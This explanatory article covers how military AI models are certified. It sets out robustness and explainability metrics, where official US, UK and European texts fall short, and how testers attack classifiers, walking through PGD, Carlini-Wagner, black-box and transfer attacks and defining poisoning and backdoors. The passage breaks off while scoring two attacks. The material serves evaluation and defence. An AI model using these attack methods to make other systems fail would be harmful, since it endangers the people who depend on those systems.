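# Explainability and robustness metrics for certifying military AI models

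## What certifying a military AI model means, and the terms used

Armed forces use machine-learned models to pick out vehicles in aerial images, steer uncrewed aircraft, predict which parts will fail next and sift intelligence reports. Before a unit relies on such a model, someone with authority has to decide that it is fit for the job. Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. To certify an AI model, defence authorities want not only a good test score but also evidence of how well the model performs when its inputs change, including when an enemy changes them on purpose, and of whether people can understand why it gave a particular output.

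Test and evaluation (T&E) means gathering and judging evidence on how a system performs. Certification draws on that work but is a separate act. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the traditional sequence in the US Air Force. In developmental testing, engineers check the parts and then the whole system against technical specifications and the contract. In operational testing, representative personnel use the system in conditions as close to combat as possible to find out whether it can do its mission. A system that fails goes back a step. A system that passes is cleared for fielding, which means it may be handed to operational units.

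Alongside this sequence, a programme needs several certifications from different authorities. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists certifications for safety, cybersecurity and software assurance, and interoperability with other forces' equipment, as well as approvals particular to a platform or mission, such as airworthiness for an aircraft or the special review for autonomous weapons. Testers supply data for all of these. The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, makes the programme manager responsible for completing the certifications.

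Accreditation is a narrower term, which in American usage means the official certification that a model or simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. The term comes from simulation, and the department now also applies it to learned models and their training data. Because developers often retrain these models, whoever accredits one must also judge which revised versions need new validation. A model may be accredited for one purpose, and the aircraft carrying it may be certified as airworthy, while the two together still lack permission to be fielded.

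Europe has no single military counterpart to its civil aviation regulator. Each country regulates the airworthiness of its own military aircraft, and existing rules do not cover the move from hand-written logic to learned models, according to *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, by Airbus Defence and Space engineers de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart.

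### The model and the system around it

The manual defines an AI model as a component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to produce outputs from inputs. An AI-enabled system is anything that uses AI for all or part of its operation, which could be an aircraft, an analyst's software or a whole chain of components.

De Cacqueray and colleagues use a hypothetical case to illustrate the difference. A tanker aircraft carries cameras that watch for aircraft coming to refuel. One piece of software shrinks and normalises each image. A neural network, the only learned component, then draws a box around the approaching aircraft and gives its type and a confidence score. A third piece converts the box's coordinates back to those of the original image. If that conversion contained an arithmetic error, the tanker would get the wrong position even if the network were right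 on every test image.

A system can also be safer than its model. Engineers can pair an unreliable model with a monitor that hands control to a simpler, safer component when something looks wrong. They may also compress the model to fit the onboard computer, which changes its behaviour. For these reasons, the manual covers testing the model both alone and integrated with the rest of the system. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations (CNAS (2025)). Most robustness and explanation metrics apply to the model, but the certifying body has to decide whether to certify the whole system.

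### Why a learned model resists ordinary software certification

With ordinary software, programmers work from written requirements, and a reviewer can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. The same is true of AI built from human-written rules, such as expert systems. The Department of Defense considers these systems "just software," and the usual test methods apply.

Developers of a learned model collect examples labeled with the right answers rather than writing the rules themselves. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match those answers well enough. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, none of which naturally corresponds to a feature such as a wheel or a gun barrel. A reviewer can read every line of the code that runs the network and still not know which vehicles it will misidentify.

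There is also no full specification to check the outputs against. Software testers rely on a test oracle, a statement of the correct output for a given input. Nobody can specify, pixel by pixel, what makes an image an image of a military vehicle, which is largely why a learned model is needed. Testers use labelled examples instead, which cover only the cases they include.

This would matter less for most engineered systems, because their behaviour between two test points is usually predictable. An aircraft that flies well at two speeds will probably fly well at a speed in between, and engineers can use physics to predict where that won't hold, such as near the speed of sound. But many learned models are brittle, meaning that a very small change in input can produce a sharply different output. According to the department's guidebook, in most cases no theory predicts where those jumps lie.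 They can occur in the middle of the system's intended operating conditions as well as at the edges. Standard methods of test design assume smooth behaviour between tested points, so they tend to make a learned model look more predictable than it is.

Models in service need retraining as conditions change, and nobody can reliably predict how much each round will change their performance. The National Academies conclude that a process that sharply separates developmental from operational testing was not designed for this and fails.

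Civil aviation has begun to address this with "learning assurance". The traditional development process is V-shaped, running down from requirements to code and back up through tests. Learning assurance uses a W-shaped process instead. The first V covers the requirements for the data, the choice and training of the model, and checks on the result. The second covers putting the trained model into real software and hardware. In the refuelling example, one data requirement is that each of four lighting conditions, from cloudy morning to sunny afternoon, must make up a quarter of the images. This process moves much of the scrutiny from code to data. That is a gain, but a dataset can meet every such requirement without determining what rule the model will learn from it.

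### An invented example, and what 95% leaves out

In this invented example, a model labels the single vehicle in an aerial image as military or civilian. Testers run it, with nobody interfering, on 1,000 images whose correct labels they know. It labels 950 correctly, so its accuracy is 95%.

An operator would first want to know how many of the 50 mistakes are civilian vehicles labelled as military and how many are the reverse. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 images show military vehicles, and the model labelled 45 civilian vehicles as military and 5 military vehicles as civilian. Its recall, the share of the military vehicles that it finds, is then 495 out of 500, or 99%. Its precision, the share of its "military" labels that are correct, is 495 out of 540, or about 92%. If the model instead missed 45 military vehicles and mislabelled only 5 civilian ones, its accuracy would still be 95%.

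Even 92% overstates the model's reliability. Suppose the first version were used over a district where one vehicle in a hundred is military. Of 1,000 vehicles, it would correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 89 of the 990 civilian ones. Roughly nine in ten of its "military" labels would be wrong, although the model had not changed. Whether an error rate is tolerable also depends on how the label is used. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) asks whether a model with 5% errors controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations.

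The operator would also ask where the 1,000 images came from. Chance alone means the true figure could be anywhere between about 93.5% and 96%, and that range assumes that the vehicles to come resemble the ones in the test, which they often don't. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier trained to tell writing about Christianity from writing about atheism. It scored 94.0% on test documents from the same collection as its training data and 57.3% on web pages from elsewhere. A second version, with many of the misleading cues removed, scored 88.6% on the original test and 69.0% on the new pages, so choosing by original test accuracy would have favored the version that did worse on new pages.

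### Robustness, and who is changing the input

Robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when its inputs or conditions change. Natural robustness concerns changes that nobody chose, such as fog, sensor noise or a new region. Browne and Bailey give the case of a vision model trained mostly on desert terrain and then sent to the jungle. Adversarial robustness concerns changes that someone chose in order to make the model fail. Fog has a frequency, so testers can sample foggy days and estimate an error rate. An enemy looks for the inputs on which the model is weakest, and the failure rate then depends on how hard the enemy tries and how much the enemy knows. (The Department of Defense's guidebook sets a stricter sense of the word: a robust model avoids unacceptably poor performance whatever the input, so an average says little about it.)

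A claim of adversarial robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks (NIST (2025)) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. A gray-box attacker falls between the two. An enemy who has recovered the classifier from a crashed drone may be close to a white-box attacker, while one who paints truck roofs and observes the result is close to a black-box attacker. Testers study white-box attacks mainly because they show the worst case.

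Attacks also differ in what the attacker targets. In evasion, the attacker alters a finished model's inputs, for example by changing how a vehicle looks from above. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training, typically by slipping altered or mislabelled images into the data. A backdoor is a poisoning attack that leaves the model behaving normally until a chosen pattern appears in the image. In model extraction, the attacker works out the model's design or parameters, often by sending it many queries. Extraction can help an attacker plan evasion, because an attack built on one model often works on a similar one. These terms aren't used consistently. The glossary of the Department of Defense's manual defines "extraction" as retrieving information from data with AI techniques, so a requirement that uses the word needs to define it.

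Researchers describe evasion with a short piece of notation. Write *x* for the original image, as a list of pixel values, and *f* for the model, so that *f*(*x*) is the label it gives. Suppose that this label is correct. The attacker looks for an adversarial example

*x* + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

for which *f*(*x* + δ) is wrong. Here δ (delta) is the perturbation, a list as long as *x* of the amounts by which the attacker alters each pixel. The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for boiling that list down to one number for its size. And ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest size that the test allows.

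The choice of norm matters a good deal. Take a grey image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. One attacker brightens every pixel by 2 levels, which hardly anyone would notice. Another brightens a single pixel by 200. Three norms are common:

| Norm | What it measures | Every pixel by 2 | One pixel by 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of pixels changed | 10,000 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 200 | 200 |
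| ℓ∞ | largest change to any pixel | 2 | 200 |

The two attacks are the same size under ℓ2, but only the first is allowed under ℓ∞ with a budget of 8. A robustness figure is therefore nearly meaningless without its norm and ε. The invented model's 95% is its accuracy at ε = 0. Its robust accuracy, the share of images it still gets right under every allowed change, can only stay level or fall as ε grows. None of these norms naturally measures how an image is changed by netting or painted panels, which an enemy on the ground can use.

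### What an explanation consists of

Explainability is the ability to explain to people how a model produced its output. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a model's decisions. Many official documents use the two words interchangeably. For image models, the explanation is usually a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output.

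A saliency map is a picture the same size as the input, brightest where a tiny change to a pixel would move the model's score the most. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compute it from the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, which takes a single backward pass through the network. For the hypothetical classifier, an analyst would see a scatter of bright and dark points and hope to find the bright ones on the vehicle.

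LIME, which Ribeiro and his co-authors introduced, produces a short list of image patches with weights, positive for patches that support the label and negative for those that count against it. The software divides the image into patches, greys out random selections of them, and records the model's score for each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear formula to those scores, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula holds only for images close to the original. The choice of patches also limits what LIME can show, because no list of patches will reveal that a label depends on an overall tint.

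SHAP divides the difference between a model's output for one image and its average output among the features of that image. Suppose the invented model's average score for "military" is 0.40 and one image gets 0.90. SHAP might assign +0.35 to the patch with the gun barrel, +0.25 to the tracks and −0.10 to the paved car park, which add up to the difference of 0.50. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) calculate these numbers by revealing the features one at a time, recording how the expected output changes at each step, and averaging the changes over every possible order. With 20 patches there are more than a million combinations, so in practice the software estimates the averages. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the difference satisfies a few reasonable conditions, but the proof assumes that a method for filling in a "missing"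 patch has already been chosen. Two analysts who choose different methods can get different numbers for the same image.

Such numbers can show that a model is right for a bad reason. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After the students saw which patches had driven the predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The military classifier could have the same flaw if most of the tanks in its training images stood on bare earth, and its 95% would not reveal it.

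The experiment was small, though, with a planted flaw and viewers who knew what a misleading correlation was. It also depended on the highlighted patches being the ones the classifier used, a property called faithfulness. Nobody can judge faithfulness by looking at the map, because a map that highlights the gun barrel is reassuring whether or not the classifier used the barrel to choose the label.

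## What defence authorities ask to be measured

An authority that wants a "robust" or "explainable" model can name only that property, or it can also specify a method for examining it, a formula that turns the results into a number, and a pass mark. For the invented vehicle classifier, the property could be robustness to adversarial inputs. The method could be to run a particular attack on 1,000 test images, changing no pixel by more than 8 brightness levels. The formula could be the share of images that the model still labels correctly, and the pass mark could be 80%. If the authority doesn't specify the method, a supplier can pick a weak attack and report a high score, and without a pass mark nobody can tell whether the score is high enough.

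Four official texts show how much defence authorities ask to be measured. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing binds American programmes. The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is a directive for every British defence project that includes AI. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is a catalogue of properties that the European Defence Agency published as an annex to a longer paper. The United States Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual American defence act, orders a common framework for assessing AI models.

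| Text | Properties | Methods | Formulas | Pass marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, testing manual | accuracy, precision, recall, adversarial robustness, interpretability | combinatorial, differential and fuzz testing; attacks on the AI | accuracy, precision and recall, in words | none; each programme sets its own |
| Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 | reliability, robustness, security, understanding | tests across and beyond the operating domain | none | none; each project sets its own |
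| TAID Working Group, annex | 45 numbered properties | simulated attacks, LIME, set questions and others | availability; a few others in words | none |
| United States Congress, section 1533 | performance, security, ethical compliance | none yet | none | none yet; standards due by June 2027 |

No text in the table has a formula for robustness or a numerical pass mark for anything.

### Which texts bind, and what they leave out

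The American manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and applies to every part of the department, which is now called the Department of War. It was still unchanged in July 2026, according to the department's official list of issuances, *DoW Manuals & Publications*.

The department wrote the manual mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It left out generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, until test procedures for them mature. The exclusion of generative AI is only partial, since test plans must still account for hallucinations, which the glossary defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. Kane and Chaudhry report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that US Central Command has already used a generative model, Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven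 Smart System in Operation Epic Fury.

The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing is non-binding. It recommends formal methods (mathematically rigorous techniques) as a supplement to physical tests, and it too leaves generative AI to a later release. It also covers the test strategy frameworks of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which have four focus areas. The office responsible for the guidebook acknowledges on its web page, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that the methods and tools for assessing AI are still emerging. This probably explains much of the vagueness in the official texts.

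The Ministry of Defence describes JSP 936 as the main policy framework for the safe and responsible adoption of AI in British defence. The directive uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice, a distinction that matters for explanations. Its cover note describes much of the directive as an aiming point, because many of the supporting tools were still in development in November 2024. Teams that can't yet comply have to understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

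The detailed guidance is in a second part, which was not public in mid-2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a project with the ministry's research laboratory. If that part contains thresholds, outsiders can't check them. The policy may also change. The Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) show that officials discussed an update with an advisory panel in December 2025.

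The European annex has no legal force, but it gives ministries and companies a common, largely borrowed vocabulary. The working group used machine learning guidance from EASA, the European Union's civil aviation regulator, for stability, generalisation and the completeness of data. It used a draft of ED-324/ARP6983, a joint European and American aviation standard, for "model correctness". Correctness there means maintaining performance under all nominal conditions within the operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which a system is meant to work, and the annex measures it by accuracy. It does not cover robustness, so a military programme that uses this definition measures only how the model performs in normal conditions. The working group also took "governability" from NATO's principles of responsible use. The term includes people's ability to disengage or deactivate a system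 that misbehaves.

### Robustness has three official meanings

The American manual lists "robustness against adversarial inputs" alongside accuracy, precision and recall as examples of what testers should measure. Its glossary explains how to calculate the other three but has no entry for robustness. A later passage on what every test strategy must contain names only accuracy, precision and recall, and requires programmes to explain how they will derive any other metrics. A programme manager reading quickly could conclude that robustness is optional.

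The rules are firmer for live fire testing, which examines whether a system survives and how lethal it is under realistic conditions. Testers must include "counter-AI techniques", and the manual lists data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction. Interrogation means querying the system for information that an attacker might then use to plan an evasion. But the manual doesn't set a perturbation budget or a minimum effort, or specify what the attacker knows. A team that tried one weak evasion attack and recorded the result would arguably have satisfied the wording.

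The European working group defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No model could literally do this, since a picture of solid fog contains no vehicle to recognise. The metrics entry lists tasks: measure delays, errors and deviations, introduce errors, and simulate attacks.

The same group's entry for reliability is of more use to someone planning a test. It lists five things to evaluate:

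- performance on data like the training data
- performance on data that differs somewhat from it
- the ability to recognise data that differs greatly from it
- the quality of the model's estimates of its own confidence
- robustness to inputs that an adversary has altered

Testers can attach a number to each of these. (The working group took the list from a Georgetown University article whose title warns that improving such metrics may not lead to reliability.)

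JSP 936 defines robustness as the ability to handle inputs outside the intended design and "respond appropriately". The ministry covers hostile tampering separately, under security, where analysts must consider an adversary who uses a misleading input to induce a wrong output.

These differences would affect a certification verdict. Suppose the invented classifier receives an image of a road under smoke much thicker than its operating domain allows. It gives no label and passes the image to an analyst. Under the British definition, that may well be robust behaviour, because the response was appropriate. Under the European definition, the model has failed, because it no longer performs as its developers intended. Under the American wording, the verdict depends on the source of the smoke, because a burning field is not an adversarial input, while a smokescreen laid to hide a convoy arguably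 is. A supplier who sells the same model to all three customers therefore can't use one robustness figure to meet all three requirements.

### The methods that testers have to choose from

The American manual gives three examples of up-to-date test techniques, all from ordinary software testing. None is a search for the strongest attack an enemy could make.

Combinatorial testing checks how a model performs under combinations of input conditions. If the vehicle images vary by four kinds of lighting, three of terrain and two of season, there are 24 combinations, and testers make sure that the test set contains each of them. This is a good way to discover that the model fails on snow at dusk, which separate tests of snow and dusk might have missed. The method can only find failures along the dimensions that the testers listed.

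In differential testing, testers run two or more similar implementations on the same input and treat any disagreement as a sign of a fault. They don't need to know the right answer, which helps where labelled images are scarce. However, if an attack on one classifier also made the others give the same wrong label, the test would miss it.

Fuzz testing feeds a system random and unexpected inputs. It catches crashes and mishandled data, but it is a poor test of resistance to deliberate attacks. In a simple model, the score might be a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, with each weight either +1 or −1. An attacker who can change every pixel by 2 levels can push each one in the harmful direction, shifting the score by 10,000 × 2 = 20,000. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about √10,000 × 2 = 200, a hundredth as much. Real networks aren't weighted sums,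 but the comparison suggests why a model can withstand heavy random noise and still fail when an attacker makes a change too small to see.

The official requirements for natural robustness are better developed and rely mainly on rules about data. The Department of Defense distinguishes four datasets. Developers train the model on one and tune it on another. They share a third, the test dataset, with the testers so that everyone evaluates the model consistently. The developers never see the fourth, the independent test dataset. It must represent operations and allow for erroneous inputs. It must also include examples unlike the training data, so that testers can see how the model performs when conditions change.

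Testers also have to define when they have tested enough. The manual suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data, and whether the test set includes the combinations of features that occur in the field. Both measures are sensible, but the manual gives no formula for either.

The British rules are similar in substance but use different terms. The American "independent test dataset" corresponds roughly to British "verification data", which a separate team uses. Verification data should be collected separately from the training data where possible, and should include cases inside, on and beyond the boundary of the operating domain. In Britain, "test data" means the developers' own test data, so a contract that requires good results only "on test data" does not require them on verification data.

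JSP 936 also warns that a synthetic image that looks right to an analyst may not be a fair test, because a model can pick up on features that a person would never notice. The ministry therefore asks teams to validate synthetic data based on the features the AI can detect.

### What counts as understanding a model

American operational testers have to evaluate interpretability, but the manual gives no method or formula for doing so. Instead, it lists things to find out about the system's users. Testers evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the range in which it performs as expected. They also evaluate whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission.

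Testers can turn these into numbers. A tester could show an operator 50 images, ask each time whether the classifier will label the image correctly, and count the correct predictions. Suppose the operator predicts 40 of 50 correctly, or 80%, and the classifier was right on 45 of the 50 images. Someone who knew nothing about the classifier and answered "it will be right" every time would have scored 90%. Any pass mark for predictability would have to take that baseline into account, and the manual leaves testers to work this out.

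The British ministry is more sceptical of explanation. JSP 936 accepts that it can be difficult or impossible to explain a learned model's individual decisions in terms that people understand, and continues: "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." On this view, thorough testing lets people judge a system's overall risk even when nobody can explain an individual output. Teams *must* identify everyone who deals with the system, work out how much each group needs to understand, and demonstrate safe behaviour outside the operating domain. But JSP 936 says only that the model *should* be interpretable, with explanations of its outputs and measures of uncertainty that its users can follow. A model that offers no explanation of individual outputs could, in principle, comply.

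If testers know a model's error rate for the conditions in which a unit will use it, a picture of highlighted pixels may add very little. But an error rate holds only for conditions like those in the test. One classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and it would have had a very low error rate on any test set in which snow also went with wolves. Explanations made its reliance on snow easier to notice. The weaker the testers' grounds for thinking that the test resembles the mission, the more useful an explanation is, provided that it reflects what the model really did. An enemy who can alter the inputs weakens those grounds a great deal.

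The TAID Working Group names ways of measuring explainability. The proposed metric estimates how relevant a piece of information is to answering a fixed set of archetypal questions. This gives evaluators something definite to score, and it can apply to written documentation as well as a model's output. But relevant information isn't necessarily true. An account of why the classifier labelled a truck as military could be fluent and on topic but wrong about what the network computed.

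The working group gives interpretability its own entry but defines it as a matter of "comprehensibility, explainability, or understandability", which barely distinguishes it from explainability. Under metrics, the entry refers readers to LIME and another method, COVAR. But LIME produces explanations and doesn't score them. It produces a list of weighted patches whether the model is simple or complex. To get a metric, evaluators would have to add a measurement, such as how closely LIME's simple formula fits the model's own scores, or how many operators can name the cue the model relied on after seeing the patches. Without a shared measurement, two companies could each report that they had "applied LIME" without providing results that evaluators could compare.

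For transparency, the working group lists five factors, including documentation, explanations and the disclosure of data sources. These come from a company blog post on how to calculate a transparency score, but the annex includes no scale or weights, so an evaluator can't calculate a score from it. Fourteen of the 45 numbered properties have "None" in the space for a metric, including predictability and usability, both of which American testers have to examine with real users.

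### Formulas that measure something else

The annex does give one formula in full, for availability, which is the mean time to failure divided by the sum of the mean time to failure and the mean time to recovery. A system that runs for an average of 198 hours before failing and takes an average of 2 hours to restore has an availability of 198 ÷ 200, or 99%. Engineers have long used this figure for radios and radars, and it is just as useful for the computer that runs a model. But it measures only the share of time the system is running, so a classifier that labels every tank as a tractor can still have an availability of 99% unless the programme counts wrong labels as failures.

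Other entries describe a calculation in words. For data in which one class is rare, the working group points out that accuracy can mislead and prefers the F1 score. The annex doesn't include the formula, which is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The earlier example supports this advice. In the district where one vehicle in a hundred is military, the invented classifier has a recall of 99% and a precision of about 10%. Its accuracy is still about 91%, but its F1 score is only about 0.18. One weakness of F1 is that it gives precision and recall equal weight, which would not suit an officer choosing targets or an analyst looking for missed convoys.

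The working group comes closest to a complete test when it addresses whether a dataset represents real conditions. The evaluator needs a function that takes a dataset and returns the probability that it comes from the intended conditions. That probability must be high for datasets that do and low for those that don't. The annex gives no numbers for "high" and "low", leaving the thresholds to be set for each use.

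The proposed metric for stability doesn't match the definitions. The working group borrows two definitions from EASA's guidance. A learning algorithm is stable if the model it produces doesn't change much when the training data change a little. A finished model is stable if the relation between its inputs and outputs holds under small changes to the input, which is close to what researchers mean by robustness. The annex names the Population Stability Index (PSI) as the metric for both but gives no formula.

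Banks use the PSI to check whether this year's loan applicants resemble the ones on whom they built a credit model. The analyst divides a quantity, such as the model's score, into bands. If *e* is the share of the original group that falls in a band and *a* the share of the new group, then

PSI = the sum over all bands of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* ÷ *e*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. When the two groups are spread over the bands in the same way, every term is zero. A common rule of thumb treats a value above 0.25 as a large shift.

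The index compares the overall distributions of two groups and doesn't track changes to individual members. For example, the classifier labelled 540 of the 1,000 test images as military and 460 as civilian. If a very slight alteration to every image flipped 200 labels from military to civilian and another 200 from civilian to military, the totals would still be 540 and 460. A PSI calculated on the labels would be exactly zero, even though the classifier was so unstable that it changed its label for 400 of the 1,000 images.

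The index can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong with the model's stability. In the district with few military vehicles, the same classifier puts the label "military" on about 10% of what it sees, against 54% in the test. The PSI is then

(0.10 − 0.54) × ln(0.10 ÷ 0.54) + (0.90 − 0.46) × ln(0.90 ÷ 0.46) ≈ 1.04,

four times the usual threshold. Nobody has altered a single image, and the model is the same model. What has changed is the mix of vehicles.

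The PSI is therefore a reasonable way to notice that a unit is using its model somewhere new, and the American manual requires timely detection of such drift. To test whether a model is stable by the working group's definition, an evaluator would compare each image's label before and after the small change and report the share that differ, which is 40% in this example. To test whether a learning algorithm is stable, the evaluator would train two models on slightly different data and count the images they label differently. An attack test goes further than either, because the evaluator searches for the small change that does the most damage.

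### Who sets the pass mark

In the American system, each programme sets its own pass mark. Developers retrain the model until it meets the programme's performance requirements, and the manual does not specify what those should be. The British ministry's JSP 936 states that the range of technologies makes it "neither possible nor appropriate to be prescriptive" about how to resolve the differences between assuring AI and assuring ordinary software. It requires clear performance targets for the operating context, and teams must demonstrate that they have met them with a degree of confidence that matches the risk of failure. If the problems of assurance present too much risk, the project must not use AI.

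A universal pass mark would be hard to defend because the tolerable error rate depends on what the model is for. The ministry also notes that some systems can tolerate wrong outputs as long as the overall result stays acceptable. But this flexibility leaves the requirement to an organisation that usually wants the system, and it allows two programmes to reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence.

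Under JSP 936, a project that replaces software or people with AI may aim for performance that is "Globally At Least Equivalent" to what went before. For a military system, the comparison ought to include an enemy who has adapted to the new model, because a model and a human analyst make different mistakes. A classifier might label 95% of vehicles correctly in ordinary images, compared with 93% for the analysts it replaces, yet fail whenever a truck has a certain pattern painted on its roof. That pattern might never mislead an analyst, and an overall comparison on ordinary images wouldn't reveal the problem.

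A target also needs a level of confidence before it is testable. Suppose a project requires 95% confidence that the classifier finds at least 95% of military vehicles. Testers could show it 59 military vehicles, chosen at random from the kind it will meet, and pass it only if it finds all 59. A model that finds only 95% of vehicles would pass slightly less than 5% of the time. If the requirement rises to 99%, with the same confidence, the model must find 299 vehicles without a miss. The calculation assumes random sampling, so it holds for fog and new regions if the sample is drawn from conditions that include them. It does not hold against an opponent who chooses or repaints the vehicles.

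The European annex defines certification as the processes that a system must go through before its release for operation, and lists its metric as "None". This is probably right, because certification is a decision, and it is more useful to ask which measurements should inform it.

Section 1533, which became US law on 18 December 2025, requires a Pentagon team under the head of the CDAO to write a standardised framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include standards of performance, test procedures, documentation and security requirements, and rules on how long a validation lasts. The team must also decide how thorough an assessment should be, based on the risk of the use. The law mentions neither robustness nor explainability, so the team will decide whether to set formulas and pass marks for them.

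| Deadline | What the department must have done |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | named the organisations that lead on each kind of AI application |
| 1 June 2027 | finished the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | assessed all major AI systems with it |

The Pentagon has to brief Congress within 30 days of completing each step, and the team itself ends on 31 December 2030.

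The framework comes at a time when the Pentagon's priorities have changed. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 puts speed first and calls for metrics that assess what a new AI capability does for the mission, according to Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The strategy also makes a model's "objectivity" a primary criterion in procurement. Mission impact is worth measuring, but a model can have a large impact in exercises where the opponent isn't trying to fool it. It is also unclear who will do the work, because the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, as Oliverio reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

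The definition of a "major" system may matter as much as the deadlines. A major system must be in operational use, have at least 500 users in the department each year, and form part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. An office assistant used by thousands of staff could easily qualify, but a target-recognition model on a small fleet of drones, with a few dozen operators, might not. The law would then not require anyone to assess that model by 2028.

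## Measuring robustness by attacking the model

How robust a model appears depends heavily on how hard testers attack it, and the American manual doesn't specify how hard that should be. For each image that the model labels correctly, a tester searches for a change within the budget ε that makes the label wrong, then counts the images for which the search fails. If each of 10,000 pixels can move by up to 8 brightness levels either way, each has 17 possible values, and a single photograph has 17^10,000 possible versions. Testers can't try them all, so they need a search that finds damaging changes quickly.

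### Following the gradient

A tester with white-box access usually searches for an attack with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD uses a loss, a number that rises as the model gets closer to a mistake. The loss is commonly −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If *p* falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the loss rises from about 0.05 to about 3. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient, which measures, for each pixel, how much the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A saliency map comes from almost the same calculation.

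Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, set out the procedure. For an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α, brighter or darker, whichever raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value.
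5. Repeat from step 2, often hundreds of times.

In symbols, with *y* for the correct label and *L* for the loss, each round computes

*x*ₖ₊₁ = Proj(*x*ₖ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₖ, *y*))),

where ∇*L* is the gradient, "sign" keeps only its direction for each pixel, and Proj is the pulling back. Take a pixel that starts at 120, with ε = 8 and α = 2. If the gradient favours brightening every time, the pixel reaches 128 after four rounds and stays there. (The name is a little misleading, since the search climbs the loss.)

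PGD uses as much of the perturbation budget as helps the attack, while Carlini-Wagner attacks look for the smallest change that works. The tester maximises *L*(*x*′, *y*) − λ‖*x*′ − *x*‖, where *x*′ is the altered image and λ sets how heavily larger changes are penalised. The search may find nothing if λ is too high, and it finds unnecessarily large changes if λ is too low, so the tester repeatedly halves the range of λ to find the smallest successful change.

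### Attacks that see only outputs

An attacker without the model's parameters can still estimate a gradient if the model returns scores, by changing the image slightly and recording how the score changes. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that already gets the wrong label and move it towards the original, keeping each step that leaves the label wrong. Such attacks need many queries, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that even label-only attacks can match gradient-based ones if run for long enough.

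An easier option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the real one. Tramèr and colleagues found that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. A tester who relies on them therefore can't refute a supplier's claim of, say, 45% robust accuracy, even if the true figure is zero.

Suppliers don't always hand over a model's parameters, so procurement tests may have to rely on its outputs alone. The TAID Working Group describes a German test kit, IABG's safeAI-kit, for which this black-box access is enough for most methods, although white-box access adds detail to some. An enemy who recovers the hardware, however, won't be limited to outputs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that any convincing threat model should at least let the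 attacker know the model's architecture and training algorithm and submit queries. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, because a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

### Turning attacks into scores

The invented vehicle classifier labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly when nobody interferes. Testers now run two attacks on it, both with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels. Attack A leaves 650 images correctly labelled and attack B leaves 600. The 950 images divide like this:

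| | B fails | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A fails** | 520 | 130 |
| **A succeeds** | 80 | 220 |

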